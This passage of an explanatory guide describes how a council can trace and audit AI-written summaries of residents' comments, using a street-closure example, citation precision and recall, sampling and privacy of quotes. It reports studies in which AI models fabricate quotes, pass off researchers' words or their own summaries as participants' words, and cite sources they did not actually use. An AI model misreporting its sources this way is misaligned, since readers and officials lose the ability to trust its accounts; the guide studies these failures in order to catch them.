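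The form should also ask for missing points before it asks for approval. Someone who has just approved a summary may look for reasons to stand by that answer, as people did when they defended choices they had never made. A better first question is "What is the most important thing in your comment that the summary leaves out or changes?", with "nothing" as a possible answer. This order probably lowers the endorsement rate, because it encourages people to look for faults. To compare its rate with an earlier one, a council should keep the old order for a random half of the residents.

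### Blind readers

Blind readers don't know who wrote a text or what result the organiser hopes for. They can reveal a change that contributors have missed or decided to accept, as they did in the UK study. For a group summary, the council would have some readers judge the comments and others judge the summary, using the same questions. No reader should see both texts, because the first would influence how they read the second.

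Take the 30 residents who support the closure only if deliveries continue. The council has five people read each comment and rate the writer's support from 0 to 100, with a different reader for every rating. Another 30 people read only the claim about this group and rate the support it describes. Suppose the comments average 62 and the claim 75. If ratings of the same text typically vary by about 20 points (the standard deviation), the standard error of the 13-point difference is

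√(20²/150 + 20²/30) ≈ 4

The 95% interval runs from about 5 to 21 points, so the claim almost certainly makes these residents sound keener than their comments do. The council can also ask the same readers how certain the residents seem, what their main reason is and what conditions they set. If readers of the summary can't identify the main reason or the conditions, the summary is probably too vague.

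Blind readers see only the words, so they may mistake a short comment for a lukewarm one or miss sarcasm that the author's neighbours would understand. It therefore helps if residents rate their own support when they first comment, as the UK writers did. If the 30 residents had given themselves an average of 74, the claim would be closer to their views than the blind readers' interpretation of their comments. An average of 60 would give the council good reason to tone the claim down, even if all 30 had approved it.

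## How to link each claim to what contributors said

Residents may approve a summary that changes what they wrote, but quote tracing doesn't depend on their approval. Somebody else, usually a model with a person checking its work, does it in seven steps:

1. Number the source statements.
2. Split the summary into claims.
3. Find candidate statements for each claim.
4. Judge whether each candidate supports the claim, contradicts it or is merely related to it.
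5. Copy out the exact words that support or contradict it.
6. Search for those words in the original statement.
7. Store the link together with its context.

### Preparing the comments and the claims

Every source statement needs a permanent number, and every contributor needs a separate one, because some people comment more than once. Talk to the City, an open-source tool that turns comments into a report of claims and quotes, takes a file in which each row holds an id, a participant and a comment (AI Objectives Institute, *Talk to the City*). Paragraphs in long submissions need numbers too, so that readers who follow a link to a 30-page position paper don't have to search through it.

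The numbers should point to an untouched copy of the text, which is harder when the text comes from a scan or a recording. Bertaglia and colleagues found that the most serious errors in their analysis of the European consultation arose before the text reached the language model. If software reads a two-column page straight across, it produces sentences that nobody wrote, and a quote from that page will still match the stored text exactly. Automatic transcripts can also differ from what people said. In *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026) tested a tool called VoicesView with residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle. It summarises what people said at council meetings, and its citations open the recording at the right moment, so a reader can check the transcript by listening.

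Splitting the summary into claims also takes care. Claim 2 of the street summary, that supporters want cleaner air and safer crossings, is two claims, and if they are left together, a quote about air would seem to cover both. But careless splitting can create errors. For example, "Some would support it only if deliveries continue" might become "some would support it" and "deliveries should continue", which loses the condition. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, warn that inaccurate or incomplete claims compromise the fact-checking that follows. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ETRACER*, avoid splitting and check whole sentences, which are also the units people read. A reasonable compromise is to keep each sentence intact and list its claims underneath, with any conditions attached.

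### Finding and judging candidates

With 200 comments and five claims, a model can compare every claim with every comment, which takes 1,000 comparisons. Forty claims and 10,000 comments would take 400,000, so a large consultation usually needs a search that first uses embeddings to find the comments closest in meaning to each claim. The model then compares the claim with only those comments.

Short queries work badly in such a search. Yan and colleagues found that a query like "housing" tended to return comments only superficially related to the subject. They instead had a language model invent a comment on the issue, then searched for real comments that resembled it. The share of relevant results rose from 49% to 84%. For claim 4, the invented comment might be "I run the bakery, and if people can't park they'll shop elsewhere". The invented comment doesn't belong in the file of source statements.

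Comments with similar embeddings can say opposite things. "The closure would ruin my shop" and "the closure would save my shop" are close neighbours, so each candidate needs a label. This is awkward for claims about groups, because one person's comment can't support "most", and "some" remains true however many people disagree. It helps to rewrite the claim as the view of a single person. Claim 3 becomes "I'd support the closure only if deliveries continue", and three invented comments would get these labels:

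| Comment | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Fine, as long as vans can reach us in the morning" | Supports | The writer sets the same condition |
| "Close it, and keep the vans out too" | Contradicts | The writer supports the closure without deliveries |
| "Delivery drivers here never switch off their engines" | Merely related | The writer takes no position on the closure |

Words such as "most", "some" and "mainly" need a count instead of a quote.

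Chu and colleagues' system, eTracer, automatically labels each source sentence as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each sentence of a finished summary. A five-sentence summary of comments containing 600 sentences would get 3,000 labels, most of them "irrelevant". In the interface they tested with readers, clicking a summary sentence highlighted the supporting source sentences in green and the contradicting ones in red. Readers could miss the contradictions if the tool highlighted only support.

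eTracer's model reads the source sentences together, because one sentence may mean little on its own. Suppose a resident writes, "I'm against it. Unless the vans can still get in, that is." The first sentence alone seems to contradict the view in claim 3, but the two together support it. The model can take in roughly 6,000 words at once, so 200 comments of 50 words each would need at least two batches. That should do little harm as long as each comment stays whole.

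In a consultation, though, a red sentence may show only that residents disagree. Chu and colleagues trained eTracer on answers to questions about subjects such as medicine and finance, where a contradicting source suggests that the answer may be wrong. The red marking would still expose "Residents agree that the street should close", since the comments of 50 opponents would turn red. It probably wouldn't expose claim 4, because someone who objects because of wheelchair access isn't denying that others fear for their trade.

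### Copying, matching and storing the quote

Bertaglia and colleagues told their model to choose the smallest passage that clearly supported a topic. Such a passage is enough to show that somebody raised a topic, but it can misstate their position. In "I'd support it if the vans can still get in", the smallest quote for support is "I'd support it". The quote should include any condition or "not" that changes its meaning.

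A computer can then search for the quote in the original. It should search only the statement that the link names, because "I support the closure" may appear in dozens of comments, and a match in another comment would hide a wrong statement number in the link. Bertaglia and colleagues combined exact matching with fuzzy matching, which accepts text that is nearly the same. Fuzzy matching accepts a quote with a different kind of apostrophe, but it can also accept one that is missing a "not". A safer method is to standardise spaces and quotation marks first, require an exact match for everything else, and have a person check the failures. In the European data, only about 190 quotes failed even with fuzzy matching, few enough to read in a day.

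Even a quote that matches the source exactly may not express its author's own view. *Finding cruxes in T3C*, which describes an experimental addition to Talk to the City, gives an example from a test on essays about AI. The system reported that Katja Grace, who writes about AI risk, considered work on AI capabilities crucial for learning about alignment. The quote was real but came from a list of other people's opinions that the essay was answering. Residents also repeat other people's opinions in order to answer them, as in "People keep saying the shops will close. They said that last time."

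The stored link therefore needs the text around the quote, or the whole comment if it is short. It also needs the question, since "Yes, definitely" supports nothing until the reader knows what the council asked. A full record for claim 3 might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | 3. Some would support it only if deliveries continue |
| Source | Statement 87, contributor 85 |
| Question | What do you think of the plan to close the street to cars? |
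| Quote | "Fine, as long as vans can reach us in the morning" |
| Context | "Fine, as long as vans can reach us in the morning. We can't carry kegs from the car park." |
| Label | Supports |
| Text match | Exact |
| Judged by | Model and version, then a named member of staff |

Readers should be able to open these fields in stages. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes an interface that connects an AI answer, the claim, the excerpt and its context in this way.

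Bertaglia and colleagues also keep a record of every passage their software filtered out as too garbled or too thin to send to the model. This practice is worth copying because a checker who finds no source for a claim can then see whether any of the excluded passages might contain one.

### Extracting claims first, or finding sources afterwards

An organiser can trace a summary to the comments in two ways. In an extraction-first design, the model extracts claims from the comments, with a quote for each. It then groups similar claims and writes the summary from the groups. In a source-afterwards design, the model writes the summary straight from the comments, and a separate search then looks for statements that fit each claim. VoicesView falls between the two because its model reads ten comments and adds citations as it writes.

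Searching for sources after a claim is written can attach plausible sources to a claim that came from somewhere else. For example, a language model might write claim 4, "Opponents mainly fear lost trade", because its training data includes many accounts of street closures in which traders object. The search then finds 12 genuine comments about trade. A reader who sees those 12 quotes beneath the claim will assume that the model based the claim on them, but the search only measured how well the comments fit the claim, not why the model wrote it.

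The origin of a claim matters even when a comment supports it. The claim is true to that comment wherever it came from, but a model that writes what usually happens may also base its emphasis on what usually happens, so real quotes can end up supporting the wrong emphasis. The origin also matters if the council tells residents that their comments shaped particular sentences.

An extraction-first design makes this less likely because the link exists before the sentence is written, but the link can still fail when the software merges claims. Bertaglia and colleagues' model produced 1,458 topic labels outside the official categories, which the researchers merged into 224. Some merges were easy, such as "Payment Processor Censorship" with "Payment Processor Pressure", but others need more thought. Wang and Kuang (2026), in *Beyond One User and One Model*, give the example of a model that proposes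 merging different disability experiences under a single label, and argue that analysts should be able to see exactly which quotes it relied on. Comments about wheelchairs and a carer's parking space on the street, for example, might both be labelled "access". A quote about parking would then seem to support a sentence about wheelchairs, so someone has to check the links again after each merge.

Even when the model writes from a list of extracted claims, it can add a claim that isn't on the list, such as that residents want free buses. The finished text therefore needs tracing with or without extraction, although extraction makes this quicker by supplying candidate sources.

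Finding sources afterwards works on any summary, including one from a contractor who kept no links. It was the only way Mahajan could check Canada's official summaries. A council that commissions its own summary can have the claims extracted first and then trace the finished text as well, which is probably better.

### Removing a source to see whether the text changes

Zaghouani's *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes a more direct test of where a clause came from. The organiser removes the source statements the clause seems to be based on, has the model regenerate the text from the rest, and checks whether the clause changes. If claim 4 disappears when the 12 comments about trade are removed, it presumably came from them. Zaghouani would combine the result of this knockout test with a similarity score. A participant might then read that contributions 47 and 92 probably influenced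 a clause, with a confidence of 0.78.

The paper only proposes this method and reports no results. A practical test would have to deal with two difficulties. First, models rarely write the same text twice, so a clause can disappear by chance. Second, where many people say the same thing, removing one of them changes nothing. Claim 1 would still appear if any single supporter were removed, although it rests on all of them together.

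The council could deal with both by removing whole groups of comments and repeating the run. Suppose it generates 20 summaries from all 200 comments, and 18 of them list lost trade as the opponents' main fear. It then generates 20 more without the comments about trade. If 15 still list lost trade, the claim comes more from the model's expectations than from the residents. If only one does, the comments were probably the source.

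Zaghouani estimates that knockout tests would cost 50–60% more than tracing by similarity alone. The paper's estimates for the whole system are:

| Participants | Processing time for knockout tests | Staff time for review | Model fees, whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | $8 |
| 5,000 | 2 hours | 4 hours | $80 |
| 50,000 | 18 hours | More than 24 hours | $800 |

The paper doesn't give the number of repeat runs behind these figures, and each repeat adds to the cost. In the street example, summarizing about 10,000 words of comments 40 times would require the model to process 400,000 words. At $5 per million words, that would cost $2, and somebody would need perhaps an hour to look for one claim in the 40 summaries. The test is therefore practical for a few disputed claims, but checking every clause in a long report this way would take a lot of reading.

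### Tracing the street summary

Tracing the five claims of the street summary backward might produce the following, with invented quotes:

| Claim | Closest quotes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Most residents support the closure | "Yes please, close it" | Genuine support, but "most" needs a count |
| 2. Supporters want cleaner air and safer crossings | "We might finally be able to breathe", "My kids could cross without me" | Genuine support for both halves |
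| 3. Some would support it only if deliveries continue | "Fine, as long as vans can reach us in the morning" | Genuine support |
| 4. Opponents mainly fear lost trade | "Half my customers come by car" | Genuine support from 12 people, but "mainly" needs a count |
| 5. Residents want free buses in return | "The buses here are always late" | Merely related, so no support |

Claim 4 passes every step of the procedure. The comments exist, the quotes match exactly, and the people who wrote them do fear for their trade. But the word "mainly" is wrong, and no quote can show that. A councillor who opens the link will probably trust the claim more, because they will see comments from 12 worried traders and none from the 38 people with access concerns. The record should therefore mark "mainly" as unchecked until somebody has counted the comments.

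Claim 5 is easier to catch if "no support" is an acceptable answer. A similarity search always returns something, in this case a complaint about late buses, and a model that has to give a source for every claim may well cite that complaint. VoicesView's model is instructed to support every claim with a citation, and Zaghouani wants every clause to have at least one source. Such rules are sensible if the model deletes claims it can't support, but they also encourage it to accept weak sources. Bertaglia and colleagues allowed their model to return nothing, and it did so for about a third of the passages it read.

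Before recording that claim 5 has no source, someone should search all 200 comments for words such as "bus", "fare" and "transport", and read any passages the model skipped. This takes a few minutes and doesn't depend on the embeddings.

### What readers can open in existing systems

According to AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024), the model in Talk to the City first extracts claims from the responses, then sorts them into topics and subtopics and maps quotes from individual responses to each claim. A reader can open a topic and then a subtopic to see the claims and the quotes behind them. AI Objectives Institute's *Talk to the City*, an archived overview of the project, mentions a report on interviews with activists in Michigan that links to the source videos. The person who creates a report can change how long the quotes are and how readily the model merges similar claims.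 Both choices affect whether a quote keeps the conditions its contributor attached, so a council should publish the settings it used.

In one version of Talk to the City, members of the public can click on a claim to open a panel and flag it, according to the *tttc-turbo documentation*. They can report that the claim is inaccurate, that it is in the wrong category, or that it doesn't belong in the data. Only the last option worked when the developers wrote the documentation, and choosing it hid the claim the next time the report loaded. A council would want a person to review flags before they take effect, or opponents of the closure could remove claims they dislike.

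Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has released two rather different versions of its sensemaking tools. The older one works with comments that other participants have voted on. It selects the statements with the clearest agreement or disagreement, excluding any with fewer than 20 votes, and summarises them under "common ground" and "differences of opinion". Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* describes citations in these sections that show the original comment and its votes when a reader hovers over them. It doesn't describe any citations for the overview, which is probably the part most officials read.

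Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* explains that the model writes each subtopic's summary from that subtopic's statements alone. This gives a checker fewer statements to search, as long as the model sorted them correctly. Organisers in Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Jigsaw's tools in 2025 for a consultation with nearly 8,000 participants.

The newer version, which Jigsaw no longer actively maintains, extracts quotes first. The model summarises the quotes for each opinion, combines the opinion summaries into a summary of the topic, and writes the overview from the topic summaries. Readers can check each opinion against the sample quotes shown under it, but a sentence in the overview is two rounds of summarising further from the quotes. By default, the report first shows quotes that score well on qualities such as reasoning and curiosity. These may make a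 group sound more thoughtful than most of its members did, so they are a poor guide to tone. Organisers can also skip the extraction and keep each response whole, which suits short comments like those about the street.

MIT Media Lab's *VoiceTrace*, still in development, has the longest planned chain. It links each finding to points and arguments extracted from the comments, then to people's exact words, and finally to the organiser's documented purpose in asking the question. Casual visitors will get a readable summary, others will be able to verify that the voices come from real events, and the most determined will be able to trace a finding to a specific community member. The link to the purpose is useful because readers would take a list of residents' demands less seriously if the council's form had asked "What would you want in return for the closure?"

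### Quotes that identify their authors

A link that traces a claim to a specific person also lets that person's neighbours identify them. The whole street would know which shopkeeper asked for a loading bay round the corner, even if he didn't sign his comment. Exact quotes expose more if the council also publishes the raw comments, as Canada did, because anyone can search for a quote and read the rest of the submission. Zaghouani warns that detailed attribution may discourage people from speaking candidly, particularly on sensitive issues.

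The council can ask for consent when residents comment, letting them choose whether it may publish their words with their name, publish them without it, or show them only to staff and auditors. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), which compares the records of four urban AI projects, counts consent as only partly documented when a record mentions it without setting limits on reuse. The form should therefore specify where quotes may appear and for how long. Refusals can distort the evidence, however. If most of the people with access concerns refuse, a claim about access will have few public quotes and look weaker than the one about trade. Publishing the number of supporting statements beside the quotes helps correct this.

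VoicesView redacts the names, street addresses, phone numbers and email addresses of private individuals before a comment reaches the model or the reader. This wouldn't hide the shopkeeper, whose circumstances identify him. VoicesView's citations also open the recording, so readers can hear the speaker's voice, although these people had chosen to speak at a public meeting. Software can disguise recorded voices too, and *Anonymization of Voices in Spaces for Civic Dialogue* (Kang, Hughes and Roy, 2024) examines how this affects empathy, trust and people's sense of being heard.

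Redaction complicates tracing. The exact search has to use the version of the comment that the model was given, or genuine quotes won't match. Readers should be able to see where words were removed, and someone should check that the quote still supports the claim without them. If the council removes "wheelchair" to protect a resident, the rest of her comment may no longer explain why she objects.

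Restricting who can see the comments avoids changing their wording. The public could see each claim with the number of statements behind it and any quotes that contributors agreed to publish. Contributors could also see the links to their own comments, and an independent auditor could see everything, though everyone else would have to trust the auditor. Zaghouani also recommends keeping only the data still needed after the process ends.

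For the street closure, the council could safely publish many short quotes from the 120 supporters, since a comment like "Yes please, close it" doesn't identify anyone. The 12 people worried about trade and the 38 worried about access are easier to recognise, so the council would need their consent to publish their exact words, or would need an auditor to check the quotes instead. Unfortunately, these are also the groups whose views the summary got wrong.

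## How to test whether the links hold

Whether the council shows its links to everyone or only to an auditor, somebody has to check that the statement behind each link supports the claim. Links can fail in five ways, and a text search finds only some of them:

| Failure | Example from the street closure | Does an exact text search find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quote | The summary quotes "We'd want free buses", which nobody wrote | Yes |
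| Wrong person | The summary presents a council officer's remark at a public meeting as a resident's view | Only if it searches the words of the person named in the link |
| Misleading cut | A resident wrote "I don't think the closure is a good idea", and the quote reads "the closure is a good idea" | No, because the comment contains those words in that order |
| Related quote | "The buses here are always late" appears under the claim about free buses | No |
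| One quote for many people | One baker's worry about losing customers appears under "Traders fear for their business" | No |

Searching the comments for the exact quote will catch a cut if the model dropped words from the middle and closed the gap. Someone has to read the whole comment to catch other misleading cuts, or a quote that is related to the claim but doesn't support it. A claim about many people also needs a count of how many expressed the view.

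Even the errors that are easiest to catch get into print. In May 2026, the New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotes in a work by an AI expert, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026).

### Two measures of support

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures that researchers still use. Citation recall is the share of claims that their links fully support. Citation precision is the share of links that support their claim. Suppose three claims in the street summary have five links between them:

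| Claim | Linked quote | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters want cleaner air and safer crossings | "We might finally be able to breathe" | Partial |
| | "My kids could cross without me" | Partial |
| Some would support it only if deliveries continue | "Fine, as long as vans can reach us in the morning" | Full |
| | "Delivery drivers here never switch off their engines" | None |
| Residents want free buses in return | "The buses here are always late" | None |

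The links fully support two of the three claims, so recall is 67%. Three of the five links count as supporting, so precision is 60%. The two partial quotes count because they support the whole claim only when combined.

An organiser needs to measure both precision and recall because each is easy to raise at the expense of the other. Linking every claim to all 200 comments would give high recall, but most of the links would be useless. If only one of a summary's five claims had a link, and that link was good, precision would be perfect but recall would be 20%. Neither measure detects views that the summary leaves out.

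Liu and colleagues had 34 people judge answers from four AI search engines in early 2023. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. Answers that people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because text copied closely from a source is easy to support but often doesn't answer the question. If the same is true of group summaries, a council that chooses the version its staff find most useful may get less accurate links.

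### How often quotes fail

Those search engines are long out of date, but sourcing was still a problem two years later. The EBU (2025), an association of public broadcasters, found serious sourcing problems in 31% of AI assistants' answers about the news. This figure can't be compared with the earlier ones because it counts whole answers, so an answer with one seriously misleading citation could fail even if its other nine were good.

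Studies of AI analysis of interviews are closer to a consultation, and their results vary widely. Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, tested Microsoft's Copilot in September 2024 on five sets of interviews and documents. They uploaded each set whole and used a single prompt to ask for themes with quotes. They then searched the data for each quote, first in full and then in parts, and counted it as fabricated if they found nothing similar. On average, Copilot fabricated 57.5% of its quotes.

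Jowsey and colleagues also checked the quotes in the original papers, all published before 2022, and classed an average of 14.8% as fabricated. That figure may be too high, because only 15 of the 54 interviews for one of the papers had been released. A genuine quote from one of the other 39 would have looked fabricated. An auditor can make the same mistake if the file of source statements is incomplete.

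De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, attributes Copilot's poor results to the procedure. De Paoli reanalysed one of the five datasets, for which Copilot had fabricated seven of its eight quotes, giving GPT-4o one interview at a time and using separate prompts for the later steps. GPT-4o produced 273 quotes. De Paoli searched the transcripts for 21 of them and found all 21, although the model had dropped words from four.

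The procedure probably made a difference, but the model had changed too, so the comparison can't show how much. The sample of 21 quotes is also small. Even if 13% of all the quotes were invented, a sample that size would contain none about one time in 20. De Paoli compares the dropped words to the way researchers normally shorten quotes, and the meaning survives in his example, but an exact search would still flag all four quotes.

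Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*, provide the most useful figures, because they checked whether each quote supported its label as well as whether it was real. They gave two models, ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, and a ChatGPT-based tool called QualiGPT the transcript of a focus group with seven people. Together, the three produced 168 quotes:

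| Result of the check | Quotes |
|---|---|
| Real, and supports the label | 147 |
| Partly matches | 5 |
| Doesn't match or doesn't support the label | 2 |
| Researcher's words, not a participant's | 14 |

The average error rate across the three was 1.2% counting only the non-matching quotes, 8.6% counting the researchers' words as well, and 12.4% counting the partial matches too. An organiser who reports an error rate therefore has to say what counted as an error. These rates come from a single two-hour discussion, so they could be quite different elsewhere.

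Two-thirds of the errors were quotes from the researchers, even though the transcript labelled their words and the instructions said not to use them. An automated check of the speaker labels could have caught all 14 of these. At a public meeting about the street, the same mistake could make an officer's question about deliveries look like a demand from residents.

Models also sometimes present their own summaries as quotes. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), 27% of the interview excerpts from one model were interpretive summaries rather than participants' words. Searching the transcripts for the excerpts would expose most of these. In *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (2026), a model picked the same quotes as human researchers but often overgeneralised their meaning, which a text search wouldn't catch.

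Invented quotes seem fairly rare when a model works through the text in small pieces and software checks the wording, as in the European consultation. The remaining problems are mostly matters of judgement.

### The 2.84% error rate for Talk to the City

The AI Objectives Institute gives a "Revised Error Rate" of 2.84% for a Talk to the City report on interviews in Michigan. Readers could easily mistake this for the share of claims still wrong in the final report.

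The report contained 529 claims. According to the process card, 26 of them (4.91%) were "flagged as inaccurate, miscategorized, or removed". Staff removed 15 of these (2.84% of all claims), and the other 11 presumably stayed in the report after correction. The model's known error rate was therefore 4.91%, not 2.84%.

*Using AI to Give People a Voice*, nishio's summary of the Institute's case study, reports that the flags came from the people interviewed. Each of the 12 participants reviewed the report and flagged claims that were inaccurate, in the wrong category or otherwise improper, and staff then edited or deleted those claims. The participants knew what they had meant, so their flags are good evidence of errors. But nobody seems to have compared every claim with its quote, and people who approve a text often miss changes to what they said, so the true error rate could easily be higher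 than 4.91%. According to the process card, up to 10% of the extracted opinions in reports so far were redundant or in the wrong category.

The team had also deleted the interviewer's words from the transcripts so the model couldn't quote them. Hill and colleagues point out that this can remove context. A council can keep the questions in the file but have software reject any quote taken from them.

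### Whether the model used the source it cites

A comment can support a claim even if the model never used it to write the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful only if the document was among those the model retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. For example, if a model writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document, the reader can't tell from the sentence and citation whether the model took the answer from that document or produced it from its training and then picked a document that agreed.

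Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalisation and report that it accounted for up to 57% of citations in their experiment. They note that citations added by a separate search after the text is finished are unfaithful by design, even when they support the text well.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with small models. A model answered a question from five passages and cited one passage for each sentence. The researchers then copied four words of the model's answer onto the end of a passage it hadn't cited, and asked the question again. The original source was still there, so a model that chose citations by meaning had no reason to change its citation.

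In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode. Between 9% and 15% of the citations moved to the altered passage on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, compared with 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three models with extra training that rewarded correct answers were no more faithful.

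Khan and Bhuyan also show how such a test can mislead. In one version, they added the words to a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time. Without the added words, the rate was 100%, because the researchers had chosen only passages the model already cited. The high rate is therefore not evidence that the added words caused the citations. Any test that alters the comments needs a comparison run with the original ones.

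The 57% and the lower rates aren't directly comparable, because Wallat and colleagues used a much larger model and counted only answers in which the added words reappeared. Neither result gives a rate for consultations, because a model may have learned from its training data who played the Joker, but it can only guess what 200 residents wrote until it is given their responses.

A council could try the same test on its own tool by adding "only if deliveries continue" to a comment about benches and checking whether the link for claim 3 moves to that comment. If it does, the tool is matching words more than meaning, and the auditor should expect many quotes that are related to their claims but don't support them. If the link doesn't move, that doesn't prove the model used the original comment. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that nobody can establish this from a model's inputs and outputs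 alone. The paper examines the model's internal components instead, which few councils could do, especially with a commercial model.

A council that only wants an accurate report doesn't need to know whether a resident's comment led to a particular sentence. But a link between the two isn't enough to justify telling her that it did.

### Whether readers open the links

Most readers don't check sources. On Google result pages with an AI Overview, an AI-written answer to the search, people clicked on one of its cited sources in 1% of visits, according to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026). Many of them probably only wanted a quick answer. But in a small study for *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), Ouyang and Narechania explicitly told 12 students to judge whether AI answers were accurate. The students still hovered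 over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time with each of the nine systems, and they were mostly satisfied with the answers.

Citations can raise trust even when they are irrelevant. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. Some answers had no citations, some had relevant ones, and some had links the researchers had taken at random from other people's questions. People trusted answers with random citations less than those with relevant ones, but more than those with none. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

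Participants checked the citations for only 9.8% of the answers that had any, and even hovering over a citation number to see the web address counted as a check. They trusted the answers they checked less than the ones they didn't. They may have found bad sources, or they may have checked those answers because they already doubted them.

Residents may be more curious about quotes from their neighbours than about web pages, particularly if they can read the quotes without leaving the summary. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research in which people engaged more with evidence built into the page, for example behind a dropdown button, than people usually do with links to other sites. A council should therefore put the quotes directly under each claim.

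Better evidence doesn't necessarily lead to a better text, though. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built PaperTrail, a tool that splits an AI answer and the scientific papers behind it into claims, then shows which claims in the answer have no support and which claims in the papers the answer omits. They asked 26 researchers to edit AI-written text in two tasks, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary source citations. The researchers trusted the AI significantly less after using PaperTrail, but they didn't edit its text more heavily and were no more or less confident in the result.

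Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to time pressure and mental effort, and participants also found the interface cluttered. With only 26 people, the study could have missed a modest difference in editing. It also measured how many characters people changed, not whether the changes were right. Replacing "mainly" with "partly" in claim 4 would correct the claim but barely affect the character count. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume officials will fix a claim when they see a warning beside it. The council should make one person responsible for resolving each warning.

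If few readers check links, and even irrelevant links can raise trust, publishing untested ones could make a bad summary more convincing. The council should audit the links before publishing them.

### How many links to check

An auditor can estimate the failure rate from a random sample of links. Suppose 60 links contain no failures. If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of this would be

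0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

If an auditor checks 60 randomly chosen links and finds no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5%, because a higher rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time. When no links fail, the auditor can estimate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of links checked, which here gives 3/60, or 5%.

If three of the 60 links fail, the best estimate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. At 1%, a sample would contain three or more failures only about one time in 40, and at 14%, it would contain three or fewer about as rarely. A larger sample narrows the range:

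| Links checked | Failures | Failure rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | Up to 5% |
| 60 | 3 | 1% to 14% |
| 300 | 0 | Up to 1% |
| 300 | 15 | 3% to 8% |

For most consultations, checking 60 links is a sensible start, because it is enough to reveal a tool that often fails. At two minutes per link, this takes two hours. A council that wants to advertise a failure rate below 1% has to check about 300 links and find no failures, which takes ten hours.

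A random sample of links can easily miss the worst claim in a summary, because popular claims have most of the links. Suppose the street summary has 250 links, of which 120 belong to claim 1 and only one, the complaint about late buses, belongs to claim 5. A random sample of 60 links has a 60/250, or 24%, chance of including that link, so about three audits in four would miss the invented claim. The auditor should also check at least a few links for every claim, or for a random sample of claims if the summary is long. Measuring recall already requires the auditor to sample claims and read all their links.

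Failures also tend to come in groups. If the software merged comments about wheelchairs with comments about parking, dozens of links might fail for the same reason. The auditor then learns much less from 60 links from three claims than from 60 links from 60 claims, and the ranges in the table are too narrow. Khan and Bhuyan handled a similar problem by treating all the sentences in one answer as a group when calculating their margins of error.

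### Who should do the audit

The auditor should have the original comments, the questions people answered and written rules for what counts as a failure. For each link, it helps to read the whole comment and note what it says before looking at the claim, because a plausible claim can influence how the auditor reads an ambiguous comment. The auditor then records whether the support is full, partial or missing, and the kind of failure, if any.

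The model that wrote the summary is a poor choice for checking the links because it is likely to repeat its own mistakes. If it wrongly linked "Delivery drivers here never switch off their engines" to claim 3, it may well approve the link when checking it. Its approval therefore adds little information, even if you prompt it to be strict. Nobody seems to have measured how large this problem is for group summaries, but avoiding it takes little effort.

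*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) used a more independent method to check an AI-written autobiography against records of the person's life. After an AI model did the first audit, two raters from a different model family each checked random samples of 60 of the book's 366 days, using the same rules. Before any rating began, the author published the random seed, the number that determines which days the software picks. This prevented anyone from drawing new samples until one gave a convenient result. A council could also publish a seed before checking a sample of its links.

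Both raters confirmed that nearly all the days failed the check. They agreed less with the first audit about the type of failure, choosing the same one of its four categories in 63% and 82% of cases. An audit is therefore probably more reliable on whether a link holds than on why it failed, at least when nearly all the cases are as clear as these were.

A different model can still share some of the first one's biases about street closures, so a person should check at least part of the sample. The council can also test the auditor, human or AI, by mixing in ten deliberately wrong links, such as real quotes attached to the wrong claims. If the auditor catches only eight of the ten, the three failures found among the 60 original links are probably an undercount. Dividing the 5% failure rate by 0.8 gives a corrected rate of about 6%, although ten planted links are too few for a precise correction.

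## How to find omitted views and wrong counts

Every link in the street summary can pass an audit even though the summary leaves out the 38 residents who object because of access for disabled people. Backward tracing starts from the summary's claims, and none of them mentions access, so the auditor has no reason to look for those residents' comments. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) that an omission leaves no text in the summary to check.

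Backward tracing can also miss wrong counts. A real quote from a worried baker can accompany a false claim about "most opponents", because one quote doesn't show how many opponents have other reasons. To check "most" or "mainly", the council has to count all 50.

### Tracing forward from the comments

Forward tracing deals with both problems because it starts from what people wrote. It takes six steps:

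1. Write a matching rule that says when a claim reports someone's main point.
2. Note each contributor's main point in a few words, without looking at the summary.
3. Look for a claim that reports this point, and write down its number or "none".
4. List all the points marked "none".
5. Group the ones that say the same thing.
6. Count the contributors behind every point, matched or not, and compare the counts with the wording of the summary.

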